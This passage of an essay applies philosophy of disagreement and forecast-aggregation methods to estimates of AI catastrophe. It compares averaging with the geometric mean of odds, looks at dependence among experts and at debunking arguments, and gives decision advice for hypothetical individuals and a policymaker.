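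Some philosophers, known as permissivists, think the same evidence can support more than one answer. If they are right, one person could rationally put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and another at 20%, because they started from different but equally reasonable assumptions. Vavova points out that both could still have reason to doubt their estimates, since people can fail to follow their own standards, often because of bias.

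*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) makes the strongest case for deference, arguing that people should give "scarcely any attention" to the view they find most persuasive and adopt an idealised consensus of experts. Lewis distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights" from her credence "all things considered". She might put a claim at 0.8 by her own lights but at 0.6 all things considered, after allowing for the views of people who are as well placed to judge.

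A reader of Lewis's essay objected that deference can make a crowd less accurate. Suppose people guess a cow's weight one after another, and each announces a mixture of the crowd's average so far and their own estimate. The more they defer, the more slowly the average approaches the true weight. If 100 people each base 90% of their guess on the crowd's average, the final average will typically be wrong by about two-thirds of one person's typical error. If they all announce only their own estimates, it will be wrong by about a tenth of that error. One reply, based on Lewis's distinction, is that people should announce their credence by their own lights, so that others can combine it, and use the more modest figure for their own decisions.

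Strong deference may also undermine itself. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of the essay, asked what a modest person should do if experts on how to form beliefs reject strong modesty. Followers of the rule would then have to abandon it. A defender could adopt a weaker rule, such as giving expert opinion most of the weight in most cases.

For AI, the more practical difficulty is the lack of a consensus to defer to. Geologists agree on the age of the Earth, but experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers give higher estimates than superforecasters, and many safety researchers give higher estimates still. Choosing among these groups requires a view about which kind of expertise matters.

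### Rules for combining estimates

People who give two groups equal weight still have to choose how to combine the groups' probabilities. One way is to take the ordinary average. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the two odds together, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability.

| Estimates to combine | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
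|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% (AI experts and superforecasters, 2022) | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 20% and 0.12% (concerned group and sceptics, 2023) | 10% | 1.7% |

The rules roughly agree when the estimates are fairly close, but differ by a factor of six when the estimates are far apart. The 2023 figures are useful only for comparing the rules, because the organisers picked people who disagreed.

The average suits someone who thinks one group is right but can't tell which. If the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, it is about 10% overall. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks each group holds part of the evidence and wants a compromise between them. With the geometric mean, a move from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a move from 1% to 10%.

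Averaging the groups' estimates before and after new evidence arrives can give different answers. Suppose someone averages 20% and 0.12% to get 10%, then sees evidence that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Her credence should rise to 53%. But if each group updates on the same evidence first, their estimates become 71% and 1.2%, which average to 36%. The 53% is the right answer for her because the evidence also makes it more likely that the concerned group was right all along, which averaging again with equal weights ignores. The geometric mean of the odds gives 15% in either order.

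A very small estimate can dominate a geometric mean. If one forecaster answers zero, as some superforecasters did, the combined estimate is zero whatever everyone else thinks. The geometric mean of the experts' 3% and an estimate of one in a billion is about 0.00055%, whereas the ordinary average is 1.5%. The lower figure might be reasonable if the forecaster had measured a one-in-a-billion chance, but such answers often mean "no".

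Someone who gives AI experts twice the weight of superforecasters, because the experts' forecasts of AI progress were better, would get 2.1% from the average and 1.5% from the geometric mean. For these two groups, the choice of rule and the choice of weights each change the answer by less than a factor of two.

### Experts who rely on the same arguments

All these methods treat each opinion as separate evidence, so they can count one opinion many times. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru is four times as likely to hold a belief when it is true as when it is false, learning the guru's opinion could raise Daniel's credence from 5% to 17%. Learning that a hundred followers agree should not raise it any further, since they would agree with the guru whether or not the belief was true.

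Goldman proves a more general point with likelihood ratios. When two experts agree on a claim, their combined ratio is the first expert's ratio multiplied by a second one. Given that the first expert believes the claim, this second ratio is the probability that the other expert agrees if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they agree if it is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the second ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence.

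Suppose Daniel hears from two experts, each with a ratio of 4. If they reached their views independently, the combined ratio is 16 and his credence should rise from 5% to 46%. If the second expert simply copies the first, it should rise only to 17%. The second expert might instead start from the first one's reasoning but check it, and so agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. That agreement has a ratio of 1.5 (90/60), so the combined ratio is 6 and Daniel's credence should rise to 24%.

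Many AI experts are probably in this middle position, because they have read the same few books on the dangers of AI and thought about them with varying care. Thirty such experts provide far less evidence than thirty independent ones would. The same may be true of superforecasters, so counting the people on each side can't settle the matter. Goldman says he would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered them, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders for their opinions.

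Even careful readers can double count evidence. Someone might read a book about AI risk, find it convincing and raise her credence to 10%, then learn that many experts also find AI dangerous. If the same book convinced them, she has already counted most of the evidence behind their view. Their agreement should still raise her credence a little, because if the book had a flaw that she missed, they might have noticed it.

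### Beliefs with a biased cause

A debunking argument tries to weaken a belief by pointing to what caused it, as when someone tells an engineer that she thinks AI is safe only because she works for an AI company. Vavova discusses G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that, in his generation, people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning and people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups had heard the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

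White (2010) examined arguments of this kind in *You just believe that because* and, according to Vavova, concluded that any force they have comes from something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that able people who heard the same arguments disagreed with him, and his choice of university matters only because it drew his attention to those people.

Vavova thinks the cause of a belief can matter in its own right. A bias that everyone shared would produce no disagreement, but learning about it should still make people less confident. In her main example, a woman reads data in an experiment and becomes convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then tell her they used subliminal images to push half the participants towards that conclusion, and won't say which half. Suppose a proper reading of the data would justify 90%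 confidence, and a manipulated reading would be worthless and leave her at 50%. She should now be 70% confident (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%).

The people running the experiment might be biased too, but they have no particular reason to think so. Vavova holds that the mere possibility of error shouldn't change a belief. A person should revise it to the extent that she has good reason to think she is mistaken, and that reason must be independent of the belief and the arguments for it.

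Most people in the AI dispute have some such reason. A safety researcher may have been worried before she studied the subject, an engineer at an AI company may not want to distrust her employer, and a superforecaster earned the title in contests that rewarded people who expect little change. Anyone who uses a debunking argument against people who are worried should therefore also use it against people who aren't, and in each case give it as much weight as the evidence of bias supports.

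Learning that a belief has a biased cause weakens the support for it but doesn't support the opposite belief. The woman in the experiment moves from 90% towards 50%, where she would have been without the data, and not towards 10%. If bias fully explained a researcher's estimate of 30%, that would not make 0.1% more likely to be right. This is why Daniel's credence ended up near its starting point after he discounted both groups.

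Debunking also has little effect on arguments that other people can check. When a safety researcher points out that developers can't explain why their models behave as they do, her salary has no bearing on whether that is true. Some evidence of bias is too weak to justify giving up a belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that such evidence can still be a practical reason to act in these "gray cases". A worried researcher might ask a sceptic to check her reasoning.

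### What four people should do

Someone with no view and no time to form one could start from the combined estimates, which put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at between 1% and 2%. The chance of permanently losing control of AI should be higher, because it also includes futures in which people survive. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since they rest on forecasts from 2022 and on a question format that may have raised the answers. The education gradient shouldn't change this person's credence at all, because it concerns moods and ratings that have little to do with catastrophe. A single researcher's estimate in the news shouldn't change it either, because an estimate usually has to be unusual to be reported.

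Ruth's case is slightly different because she already puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred thousand. The superforecasters' median is 380 times as high. Some superforecasters gave figures as low as hers, but she should raise her estimate a lot unless she knows something most of them missed.

Someone who has studied the arguments should keep two estimates, one based on her own judgement of them and one that also takes account of other people's views. Suppose her own estimate is 20%. If she gives it and the combined 1.7% equal weight, her overall credence is about 6% by the geometric mean or 11% by the average. She should give the 20% when people ask what she makes of the arguments, and use the lower figure for her own decisions. Equal weight may be too much for her own view, because many of the forecasters spent months hearing both sides and have probably met her arguments before.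 She would need to have found something new to justify trusting her own judgement more than theirs.

An official who sets policy must decide what to do as well as what credence to hold. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction implies about 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3% implies 240 million. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth would save 3 million lives in expectation on the lower estimate and 24 million on the higher one. If the measure itself caused far fewer than 3 million deaths, the official could adopt it without deciding which group is right.

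Suppose instead that the measure would delay new medicines and cause 10 million deaths. The two estimates now give opposite answers, and so do the two rules for combining them. The measure would save an expected 13.5 million lives using the average and 8.6 million using the geometric mean. An official who thinks either group could be right, and has no reason to favour one, should use the average, because expected deaths rise in direct proportion to the probability. The measure is then worth adopting, but only just. With a decision this close, it may be worth paying for evidence that could help decide between the two views, such as independent tests of whether AI systems can evade human control, before committing to a measure that would be hard to reverse.
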